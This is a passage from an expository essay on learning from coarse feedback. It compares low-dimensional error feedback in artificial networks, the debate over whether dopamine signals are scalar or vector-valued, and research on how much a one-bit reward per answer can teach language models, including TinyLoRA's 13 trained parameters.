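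*Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024) restricts the nudge for each weight matrix to a low-rank pattern, on the grounds that the true gradients of language models have a similar form. On models with 30 and 66 billion weights, this method scored higher than Malladi and colleagues' method in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than 3 percentage points. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from more accurate estimates.

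The third way to reduce the number of trials is to replace some of the guessing with calculation or with richer feedback. Williams showed that a network can confine its randomness to the output units and use *backpropagation* for the rest. Backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, starts with the error at the output and works backward through the layers, using the connection weights to calculate how much each unit contributed. The reward then only needs to reflect the final choice, and backpropagation divides the credit among the weights. Reinforcement learning for language models relies on this combination.

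### Feedback with as many numbers as classes

Backpropagation gives every unit its own error signal, so a layer with 512 units receives 512 separate numbers for each example. Neuroscientists have little evidence that brains do this, partly because the backward path would have to use exact copies of the forward weights. In *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, Hanut and Kadmon (2025) tested how many error signals a network needs for training.

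A network can send its error backward through a bottleneck, even though its forward path has none. One set of feedback weights, P, compresses the error from the next layer into r numbers. Another set, Q, expands those numbers into a signal for each unit. The whole layer shares the r numbers, but each unit responds to them through its own row of Q, much as a neuron responds to a hormone through its own receptors.

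The first test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network with four layers of 512 units. When r was 10 in every layer, the network was as accurate as one trained with backpropagation. Early layers did well with fewer than ten numbers, apparently because later layers adjusted to compensate. A network with only 64 units per layer and unrestricted feedback did much worse, so the large network was still using its full width.

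The number of feedback dimensions needed depended on the task. Hanut and Kadmon trained the same network on groups of 50, 75 and 100 categories from CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories. Its accuracy matched backpropagation when the feedback had one dimension per category. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, they cut the feedback to a half, a quarter and an eighth of each layer's width, and accuracy dropped noticeably only at an eighth. At that size, the feedback to the narrowest layer, which had 64 channels, had 8 dimensions, fewer than the ten categories. A transformer, the design behind most language models, also learned CIFAR-10 with ten-dimensional feedback and sometimes did slightly better than with backpropagation.

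These results depended on training the feedback weights too. Earlier work on *feedback alignment* had shown that full-width feedback can be fixed and random, because the forward weights gradually align with it. This method fails when the feedback is also narrow. Suppose a network has two outputs and the feedback path carries only the sum of their errors. If one output is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, the sum is zero and the hidden layer receives no correction, although both outputs are wrong. The output layer still receives its own errors, but it can only use what the hidden layer provides.

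Learning in the hidden layer stops whenever the feedback path maps the remaining error to zero, and a path with fewer dimensions than the error does this for many different errors. Hanut and Kadmon confirmed this in a linear network with 64 outputs and eight-dimensional feedback. Their analysis showed that learning with a random feedback path could still end at a wrong solution, even though random projections with enough dimensions have been proven to roughly preserve the geometry of data.

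Training Q alone did not solve the problem, because Q can only expand the part of the error that P keeps. Hanut and Kadmon therefore trained P to follow the directions in which the error varies most, using a rule that needs only local information. Q learned from the layer's activity and the compressed error. With both P and Q trained, the linear network recovered the eight strongest components of the data. In a classifier, the errors vary mainly in about as many directions as there are categories, so that many dimensions were enough.

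The number of feedback dimensions also affected what the network learned. In a simple model of the visual system, low-dimensional feedback led units in the artificial retina to respond to a bright center with a dark surround, or the reverse, as cells in mammalian retinas do. With high-dimensional feedback, the units responded to edges at particular angles, even when the forward path was narrow. Hanut and Kadmon caution that no evidence suggests error signals travel from the brain to the retina.

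Ten numbers are a small signal for a network with more than two million weights, but they carry much more information than a reward does. They identify the correct category and the ones the network scored too high, whereas a reward would show only that the answer was wrong. All of these experiments also involved sorting images into a fixed set of categories. For a task such as writing text, it is less clear what should replace the number of categories.

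### One error vector for every layer

A network can learn without feedback paths if its structure is restricted enough. In *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector*, Clark, Abbott and Chung (2021) sent the same list of output errors to every hidden unit, with no feedback weights.

A hidden unit may raise an output through one route and lower it through another. Such a broadcast therefore isn't enough to tell whether the unit should become more or less active unless the later weights are also known. Clark and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving each hidden unit a separate value for every category and allowing no negative weights beyond the first layer. Raising a unit's value for "cat" can then only raise the network's final score for "cat" and has no direct effect on the score for "dog".

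To update a weight, the rule multiplies each of the sending unit's values by the error for the same category and adds the results. If a unit holds 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the network's scores are 1 too high for "cat" and 1 too low for "dog", the total is 2 − 1 = 1. Because the total is positive, the weight goes down if the receiving unit is active. This is a three-factor rule in which the third factor is a list of numbers. Clark and colleagues proved that every update has the same sign as the true gradient for that example, although its size may be wrong.

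On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network trained this way misclassified 47.6 percent of test images, compared with 47.0 percent for the same network trained with backpropagation. A convolutional network had an error rate of 33.7 percent with this method and 30.9 percent with backpropagation. Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each layer through fixed random weights, did much worse in convolutional networks, with an error rate of 44 percent at best. However, the special design itself also raised error rates. An ordinary convolutional network trained with backpropagation had an error rate of 28.8 percent, and in another type of network the restrictions raised the error rate by almost 9 points.

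Clark and colleagues also measured the angle between their updates and the true gradient. It was usually below 20 degrees in the earlier layers when training began, and rose to about 45 degrees or less. By the formula for random nudges, a network with only 10,000 weights would need 10,000 trials to reach 45 degrees, whereas the broadcast errors reached it with a single example.

Brains have no known counterpart to a unit with ten separate values. Clark and colleagues suggest that a group of neurons could serve as one unit, with a separate neuromodulator for each category, or that one neuron could handle the categories in turn. Both ideas are speculative, and the first would require many neuromodulators.

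### Signals that control learning itself

A broadcast signal can also control how learning happens. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that dopamine carries the reward prediction error, while three other neuromodulators control settings of the brain's reinforcement learning. In his scheme, serotonin controls how much distant rewards count compared with immediate ones, noradrenaline controls how random the animal's choices are, and acetylcholine controls the learning rate.

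Changing one of these settings, the learning rate, can have a large effect. In the earlier lever example, each try moved a lever's value one tenth of the way toward the latest reward, and the newly hungry animal needed seven tries of each lever to prefer the food. If each try moved the value halfway, two tries of each would be enough. But a single unlucky result would also cut the value of a good lever in half. A high learning rate is therefore useful after the world has changed and harmful when results vary by chance, so it makes sense for a separate signal to adjust it.

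Doya's division of labor is probably too neat. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that several neuromodulators often contribute to the same task. The visual cortex experiments also fit the scheme poorly, since noradrenaline and serotonin determined whether synapses grew stronger or weaker. Doya's proposal is more useful as a list of the quantities a brain has to control than as a guide to which chemical controls each one.

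An artificial network can learn to produce such a signal for itself. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, gave each connection a fixed weight w and a changeable part h:

strength of connection = w + ah,

where a sets how much the changeable part matters for that connection. At each step, h changes by M(t) times a record of recent activity in the two units. The network computes M(t) as one of its own outputs, so it controls when its connections change and in which direction.

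Within a training episode, only h changed, and M(t) controlled the change. Between episodes, ordinary gradient descent adjusted w, a and the weights that produce M(t), so that the network would learn well in the next episode.

In one task, each episode had four new random patterns, one of which was the target. The network saw two patterns at a time, answered whether the target was among them, and received a reward or a penalty. It had about 15 trials to work out which pattern was the target. Networks that controlled their own plasticity learned to do this, while networks with fixed or automatically changing connections failed. In another task, the network had to find a hidden reward in a maze and return to it from random places, and self-controlled plasticity again worked better than automatic plasticity.

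The benefit was much smaller in predicting the next word of a text. This was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 104.3 for a standard network to 103.8 with automatic plasticity and 102.7 with self-controlled plasticity. Adding eligibility traces to self-controlled plasticity lowered it only slightly more, to 102.5. In a larger network, self-controlled plasticity reduced perplexity from 62.5 to 61.4.

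Miconi and colleagues' networks could make good use of a single number, M(t), because earlier training had set how strongly each connection would respond to it. That training used backpropagation, which gives each unit a detailed error signal. Miconi and colleagues compare this slow outer process to evolution, which could likewise have shaped how synapses respond to dopamine before an animal learns anything.

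## Is dopamine one number sent to the whole brain?

Dopamine, the best-supported candidate for a shared learning signal in the brain, carries several numbers at once, though very few compared with the number of synapses it acts on. For about two decades, the standard account was that a small population of cells sends a single number, the reward prediction error, to much of the brain. Recordings from individual cells have since shown that dopamine neurons differ in the size of reward they are tuned to and in how far ahead their predictions reach, and that some barely respond to reward at all.

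### A light and a drop of juice

The classic evidence is a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how monkeys saw a flash of light and then received juice or apple, while electrodes recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. At first the neurons did not respond to the light and fired a burst when the reward came. After training they fired at the light instead, and if the reward didn't come, their firing dipped below its usual rate.

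One equation covers all of this. It is the prediction error of the reward-bases model with only one kind of reward:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old).

V(old) and V(new) are the learned values of the situations the animal has just left and just entered.

Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and V(old) moves by half of each error. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the wait before it is worth about 0. On the first trial, the error is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice, which raises the light's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at the light and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the juice. After many trials, the light is worth 1, so the error is 0.9 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, the error at the time it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

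Some of this arithmetic seems to be built into the wiring. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) examined neurons in the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia) that drive dopamine neurons. During long trains of stimulation, dopamine settled below its baseline, and it settled lower with faster stimulation. The equation predicts this, because when no reward comes, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if the value stays at 1 and −0.2 if it stays at 2.

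Anatomy and early experiments made a single broadcast plausible. Dopamine neurons sit close together in the midbrain but send fibers to many regions (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*). A single fiber can branch through about a cubic millimeter of striatum, and the dopamine it releases drifts to receptors beyond the nearest synapse, so it is badly suited to sending a separate signal to each connection. In early experiments, most of the neurons responded similarly to an unexpected reward.

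### Different reward sizes and different horizons

A learner that stores only the average reward cannot tell a sure reward of 5 from an even gamble between 0 and 10. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) proposed that dopamine neurons together cover the range of possible rewards, because some react more strongly to positive prediction errors and others to negative ones.

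In the gamble, a predictor that reacts equally to positive and negative errors settles at 5. If it reacts three times as strongly to positive errors, it settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. If it reacts three times as strongly to negative errors, it settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 should then lower the firing of the "optimistic" neuron (7.5) and raise that of the "pessimistic" one (2.5), whereas a single shared error would move both in the same direction.

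To test this, the researchers analyzed recordings from mice that received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microliters, in unpredictable order. For each neuron, they found the reversal point, the drop size at which its firing neither rose nor fell. These points differed between neurons by more than noise could explain, and neurons that amplified positive errors had higher reversal points. The spread of rewards could be reconstructed closely from the firing rates, although the reconstruction assumed that the neurons followed the researchers' model.

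All these numbers still concern the amount of reward. In this task, the size of each drop of reward largely determined how every neuron responded, so the population's activity varied mostly along a single curve, much as a circuit's activity does when the level of one hormone changes.

*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. In one task, mice smelled one of four odors and received water 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later, depending on the odor. According to the 2023 preprint, Masset and colleagues recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons and analyzed 50. The discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

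For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.35, a reward 3.75 seconds away counts for 2 percent of its full value, while for one at 0.77 it counts for 38 percent. The second response is 19 times the first, but with a delay of 0.6 seconds it would be only 1.6 times as large. Because this ratio depends on the delay and not on the size of the reward, two such neurons together can separate a small reward that is close from a large one that is far off, which a single value can't do.

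The same idea explains why dopamine often ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, which some had taken to mean that dopamine signals value rather than error. Masset and colleagues recorded 90 neurons in mice while a virtual corridor moved past the animals toward a reward. Activity ramped up in 53 neurons and down in 32. Suppose the value of the animal's position grows by a quarter at each step. A neuron with a γ of 0.9 then has an error of 0.9 × 1.25 − 1 = 0.125 times the current value. Since the value grows as the reward gets closer, so does the error, and activity ramps up. With a γ of 0.7, the error is −0.125 times the value, so activity ramps down.

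In the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, discount factors in one task had a correlation of 0.45 with those in the other. This moderate correlation suggests that a neuron's horizon is partly a lasting property of the cell. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of variety in a model that learns which reward amounts tend to come with which delays.

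A researcher can decode the delay from the combined recordings of 50 neurons, but a synapse receives only the dopamine that reaches it. The variety among neurons matters most for learning if different places get different mixtures of dopamine signals, as they do in rats. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum and found the longest time horizons in the ventral part and the shortest in the dorsolateral part.

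### Errors about pieces of a task

Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues at Princeton recorded 303 dopamine neurons while mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides, then turned toward the side with more towers. Some neurons responded to towers on one side and others to the mouse's position or movements, but their responses to the reward were much more alike. Nathaniel Daw, a theorist who worked on the data, told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard model to fit easily, but it did not.

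Daw, Witten and colleagues published a revised model in 2024, in which each neuron receives information about only part of the situation. The total value is a sum of parts, one for each feature. If there are N parts, neuron i signals

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(new) − Vᵢ(old).

The δᵢ sum to the original δ. Suppose a new tower raises the part of the value that depends on towers by 0.3, while the part that depends on position falls by 0.1. Ignoring discounting over such a short step, one neuron signals 0.3 and another −0.1. If their dopamine mixes completely in the striatum, the synapses there receive a single number, 0.2, exactly as in the one-number theory, however much the neurons differ.

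The model also predicts that a tower on the side that is already ahead should produce a larger response than one on the side that is behind, because it makes a correct choice more likely. A plain visual response would not show this difference, but a new analysis of the mouse recordings found it. Joshua Dudman, whose group has a competing theory, objects that the model matches the data qualitatively but not quantitatively. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) found visual responses that fit the model but noted that they could come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes vision, instead of from the striatum.

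Dopamine can also track prediction errors that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue follows another before either was associated with reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues. An earlier rat study, *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019), reports that the pattern of activity across a small group of neurons revealed which event the animal had mispredicted, but single neurons and the group average did not. It is unclear whether the striatum can use that pattern, because it would be lost if dopamine from different neurons mixed.

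### A teaching signal without value

The strongest evidence that one number is not enough comes from the tail of the striatum, its rear part. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port after mostly low tones and to another after mostly high ones. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum in 7. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose for rewards and dipped when they were missing. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere and hardly responded to the outcome.

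Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the tail signal is an *action prediction error*, which is the action taken (counted as 1) minus how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse turns left after a low tone 90 percent of the time, another left turn gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. After an unfamiliar sound, when left and right turns are equally likely, a left turn gives an error of 0.5.

The recordings showed this pattern. The tail signal shrank as the mice learned, and changes in speed and turning angle could not account for the decline. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again, although the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal.

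Stimulation experiments showed that this dopamine signal drives learning. The researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a port, on trials where the sound favored the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere. The mice became biased toward that side over the session, but the light did not change their choice on the trial in which it came on. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment did not produce the bias, and neither did stimulating the tail when the outcome arrived.

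A system that only repeats past actions cannot discover which ones are worth repeating. In the team's simulations, a learner that used only action prediction errors kept choosing at random. When combined with an ordinary reward learner, it sped up learning once the right choices had become common, and later took over the habit. Experiments in mice were consistent with this account. Mice without dopamine neurons projecting to the tail learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance, and silencing the tail's own neurons affected choices only after a mouse had learned much of the task.

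The term "action taken minus action predicted" has the same form as y − p in Williams's REINFORCE rule. In REINFORCE, this difference is a local record that improves behavior only because a reward multiplies it. In the tail of the striatum, the difference itself seems to be the teaching signal, so the mouse learns to repeat the action.

Even this region may carry more than one dopamine signal. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as air puffs and loud noises, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons could carry the different signals.

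### Errors for single neurons in the cortex

Outside the dopamine system, learning signals may be far more specific. According to MIT's account of work by Valerio Francioni and colleagues, neuroscientists had doubted that living circuits could send each neuron its own error, as backpropagation does. The team used a brain-computer interface in which the activity of particular cortical neurons turned an image toward or away from a target. Because the researchers chose how each of these neurons affected the image, they knew which ones helped and which hurt.

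The preprint *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* compares activity in neurons' cell bodies with activity in their dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. The signal in the dendrites depended on the neuron's role in the task. If the brain broadcast one error to every neuron, the dendrites of helpful and unhelpful neurons should have received the same signal.

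Francioni and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in February 2026 as *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*. According to the published abstract, the signals predicted how activity would change over learning, and disrupting them with light disrupted learning, so the evidence is more than correlational. However, the interface gave each chosen neuron an unusually direct effect on the outcome, and a neuron's contribution is much harder to work out in ordinary behavior. The finding weakens the assumption that a brain must learn everything from coarse signals, though it doesn't suggest that dopamine itself is any less coarse.

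### Looking back from a reward

A different challenge concerns what dopamine signals. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to look back for its cause. They called their model *adjusted net contingency for causal relations*, or ANCCR.

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, and 9 of an animal's 10 rewards come just after it. Only 9 percent of the tones lead to a reward, but an animal looking back from its rewards would find that the tone came before 90 percent of them, which makes it an obvious candidate for their cause. The brain would still have to compare that 90 percent with how often the tone comes before any random moment. Otherwise, a constant hum would seem to cause every reward, because it comes before all of them.

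Namboodiri objects to the standard model partly because it requires an animal to track the time since every cue that might matter, which he considers impossible. His group also ran 11 experimental tests and reports that ANCCR predicted dopamine release better in each. In one, mice repeatedly received sugar they could not predict. Under the standard model, the dopamine response should shrink with repetition, but it grew.

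Joe Paton, who studies the same neurons in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that his group had run the tests on other versions of the prediction-error model and could explain most of the data. He thinks Jeong and colleagues refuted one version, not the whole class. Namboodiri accepted the point but replied that different papers then need different versions, and a theory is hard to test if some version of it can always be made to fit. That seems a fair complaint. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that the original theory is probably too simple, but defend an extended form of it.

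Later experiments have not ended the dispute. Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. These weakened the response to the original cue more when nothing signaled them than when another cue did, which the team took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues in reply that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every signaled reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, so a backward-looking learner would also keep the association.

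*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain with the standard account. Across many conditions, mice learned from each reward in proportion to the time since the last one. When cue and reward were paired a tenth as often, the mice learned about ten times as much from each pairing, so they learned about the same amount per hour. A prediction-error model could reproduce this with an adjustable learning rate but not a fixed one, and we would still need to explain why the rate follows the time between rewards so closely.

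Either signal, "better than expected" or "something important happened, look back", could be one number sent to the whole brain. The two accounts disagree about how the brain computes that number and what synapses do with it, so their heated dispute matters less to the question of coarseness than it may seem.

### A hormone that amplifies dopamine

One broadcast signal can also change the strength of another. In November 2025, Carla Golden, Christine Constantinople and colleagues at New York University published *Estrogen modulates reward prediction errors and reinforcement learning* in Nature Neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Sex hormone boosts female rats’ sensitivity to unexpected rewards* describes the task. Thirsty rats poked their noses into a central port and heard a tone that signaled how much water was on offer. They could wait for the water at a side port or give up and start over.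 Rats generally start the next trial sooner when recent rewards have been large.

When estradiol, the main form of estrogen, was high in their cycle, female rats made this adjustment faster than males and than females in other stages. Rats whose estradiol varied more also changed their behavior more. Estradiol had no effect on how long the rats would wait for a given amount of water. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers concluded that the hormone affected learning but not decision making.

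A dopamine sensor showed larger rises for better-than-expected offers and larger falls for worse ones when estradiol was high. In the simplest description, the hormone sets a gain g, and each lesson changes a stored value by

ΔV = αgδ,

where α is the learning rate. With an α of 0.1 and an error of 1, raising g from 1 to 1.5 raises the change from 0.1 to 0.15. A synapse could not tell this apart from a higher learning rate. Nor does the hormone add a dimension to what the synapse receives at any moment, which is still the single product gδ. It adds a slow control that works over days on a signal that changes within a second.

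The team also found fewer of the proteins that clear dopamine after its release. *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* (2026), a review, adds that reducing estrogen receptors in the midbrain abolished the sensitivity to reward, so the hormone probably plays a causal role. Slower clearance explains larger peaks well but deeper dips less obviously, because dopamine has to be cleared before its level can fall.

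It is also unclear how much of dopamine's effect on behavior comes from learning. Activating dopamine fibers in the nucleus accumbens made the rats start their next trial sooner. They may have learned to do this, or the dopamine may have made them immediately more eager without changing any synaptic weights.

Estradiol probably does more than scale the whole dopamine signal by one factor. In *Dopamine dips during unrewarded actions promote punishment-resistant reward seeking*, Mwenda, Nadel and colleagues (2026) altered estradiol in female mice over a long period. They expected larger dopamine peaks after rewarded actions but found deeper dips after unrewarded ones, and the mice kept seeking reward despite punishment. Using light to produce such dips made this behavior develop faster in both sexes. These results suggest that estradiol can act on dips and peaks separately. They may not conflict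 with the rat study, since the species, task and length of treatment all differ.

### How many numbers reach a synapse?

Calling dopamine a scalar, meaning a single number, is most accurate within a small patch of striatum, where fibers from many dopamine neurons overlap and neighboring synapses probably receive much the same mixture. The description fails across the striatum as a whole because different regions receive different signals. The ventral part receives something close to a reward prediction error, the tail receives signals about actions and threats, and the time horizon changes from one region to the next.

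Nobody has measured how many separate signals dopamine carries. The number of dopamine neurons sets a rough upper limit, since each neuron sends the same spikes down all its branches. Local control of dopamine release could raise that limit, as it may in crabs. The actual number is probably far lower than the limit, because so many of the neurons respond alike to reward. Even if every neuron carried a separate signal, each fiber passes so many synapses that eligibility traces and other local records would still have to do most of the credit assignment.

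A few extra dimensions in the signal can still greatly reduce the number of trials. By the formula for random nudges, a learner with 10,000 weights and one reward needs about 10,000 trials to estimate the gradient's direction to within 45 degrees. If the weights are split among ten regions, each with an error that depends only on its own 1,000 weights, about 1,000 trials are enough. Real regions would gain less because their errors overlap.

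Noise in the dopamine signal may limit learning as much as the number of dimensions does. In a 2023 study led by Nicolas Tritsch, dopamine in the striatum rose and fell constantly while mice sat still with no task. Rewards increased dopamine, but the background fluctuations overshadowed the increase. Tritsch doubts that neurons could learn about reward from changes in dopamine alone. If a synapse can't distinguish the response to reward from the background, sending it a second or third number would help little.

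## How much can one reward per answer teach a language model?

A language model's reward can be even simpler than a dopamine signal, and it is much easier to measure because a program produces it. Developers usually train these models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, across trillions of tokens of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* does the same with a much smaller set of example answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples of such programs. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed.

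Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning provide feedback on every token. Reinforcement learning often provides only one yes or no for a whole answer, yet DeepSeek's model learned to solve hard competition problems mostly from this kind of feedback.

### One bit per answer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, so each token adds only about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a score that carries at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an answer may take a million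 tokens. By these figures, pretraining offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

Ord points out that these are upper limits. A model may not learn everything the reward could teach it, and partial credit could raise the limits. A bit about whether a task succeeded may also be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He needs these caveats to explain why reinforcement learning plainly worked with so little information. His best guess is that it makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on, without the wide and unplanned improvements that came from more pretraining.

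If a reward provides so little information, a model should need to change very little to absorb it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which the AI company published in September 2025, tested this with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), small sets of trainable numbers added to a frozen network. For each weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scale and training changes only B and A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 numbers.

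The prediction follows from the REINFORCE rule, in which the reward sets only the size and sign of each update. The model and its answer determine the rest, so all the information in the update about whether the answer was right comes from the reward. A yes-or-no reward provides about one bit, however many weights the model has.

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million numbers, each of which could probably store about 2 bits. With the best learning rate for each method, training the adapter reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. A larger experiment with a Qwen model on harder problems gave the same result, and the models began to backtrack and check their work with both methods. In supervised fine-tuning, however,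 small adapters fell behind once the data contained more information than they could hold.

The one-bit limit applies to this family of learning rules, not to reinforcement learning in general. An agent that also learned to predict the consequences of its actions could gain much more information from each attempt.

### Thirteen numbers

Three million numbers were still far more than the rewards could fill. To find out how much smaller an adapter could be, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed TinyLoRA. Its formula is

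W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest rank-one components of W, of which Morris and colleagues kept the top two. Each P is a fixed random matrix, here 2×2. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each random mixture of the two components the model adds to W.

Several weight matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, has 196 matrices to adapt. Sharing one number among every 16 of them gives 13 numbers, which is probably where the 13 comes from. This kind of adapter closely resembles a broadcast signal, because many matrices receive the same number but each changes differently, depending on its own U, Σ and V.

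Morris and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school math word problems. The model went through the problems three times and wrote four answers to each, and an answer earned a reward only if its final result exactly matched the correct one. They used GRPO, a learning rule that compares answers to the same problem. For every adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and reported the best, averaged over three runs.

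Before training, the model solved 76 percent of the test problems. Training a single number added about 4 points, training 13 raised the score to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. With supervised fine-tuning, 13 numbers gave 83 percent and 120 gave 84 percent.

The model wrote 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 answers, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits. In practice they contained fewer, because 91 percent of answers were right, and at that rate a score carries about 0.44 bits. The adapter's 13 numbers took up 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Even at 0.44 bits per answer, the rewards supplied nearly 190 times as much information as the adapter could store, so the adapter, not the reward, limited how much the model could learn. Training changed the weights, so this was teaching, but the result was as short as a message that selects, since its 208 bits pick one of about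 4 × 10⁶² possible versions of the model.

The rise from 76 to 91 percent may overstate what the model learned. In the same paper's results on harder tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raises its score only to 91.8. The model that starts at 76.0 there is the 3-billion-weight one. Morris and colleagues took those starting scores from an earlier study, so a different prompt or setting may explain why the 7B model's two starting scores differ. If 88.2 is the fairer starting point, training 13 numbers added less than 4 points.

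The harder tests are better evidence. Training 13 numbers on 8,523 difficult problems raised the model's average over six tests from 40.3 to 50.1 percent. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2 percent, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2 percent. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, and training 196 gave 87 percent.

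Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance, and training fewer than five barely helped them. All the tests were in mathematics.

### Why so little is enough

The simplest explanation, suggested by Morris and colleagues, is that the knowledge was already in the model's weights and training mainly changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones, which fits this explanation if larger models have more stored knowledge.

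Stored knowledge doesn't explain why supervised fine-tuning did so much worse with the same 13 numbers. The hypothesis is that repeated sampling separates what matters from what doesn't. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem. Two check the arithmetic and are right, and two skip the check and are wrong. One right answer and one wrong answer begin with "Sure". The average reward is 0.5, so each right answer counts as +0.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. The answers that check the arithmetic total 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while those that begin with "Sure" total 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A model that learned from a single worked solution containing both habits would copy both, because nothing in the solution marks one as more useful.

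Random gains and losses rarely cancel so neatly in four answers, but over many answers they become small compared with a steady gain. Suppose a useful habit gains 0.1 per answer on average, and a useless one gains or loses 0.5 at random. After 100 answers, the useful habit has gained 10 and the useless one has typically drifted by about 5. After 10,000 answers, the figures are 1,000 and 50.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the model learned from its own answers in reinforcement learning but from answers from elsewhere in supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on a model's own answers might give different results.

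Beren Millidge, who at first agreed with arguments like Ord's, gave a similar explanation in July 2026. He argues that pretraining provides far more bits than a reward does, but that most of them have little to do with success at the task, while the reward's few bits all concern it. Predicting one particular word in the middle of a solution usually has little bearing on whether the solution works, so the extra bits act as noise when the goal is a working solution.

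Millidge pictures learning as a descent through valleys that contain smaller valleys. Late in pretraining, the noise in the updates is as large as the useful signal, so the model bounces across the entrances of the smaller valleys without entering any. A reward for one kind of task gives a signal clear enough for the model to enter one. This would explain why large gains can appear within ten steps, and why they often stay close to the rewarded task. Millidge still accepts the basic count of bits. He thinks reinforcement learning can move a strong model a short distance in a precise direction, but could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers now often add *mid-training* for this reason. It is a stage of pretraining on text that resembles the target tasks, so that some attempts succeed from the start.

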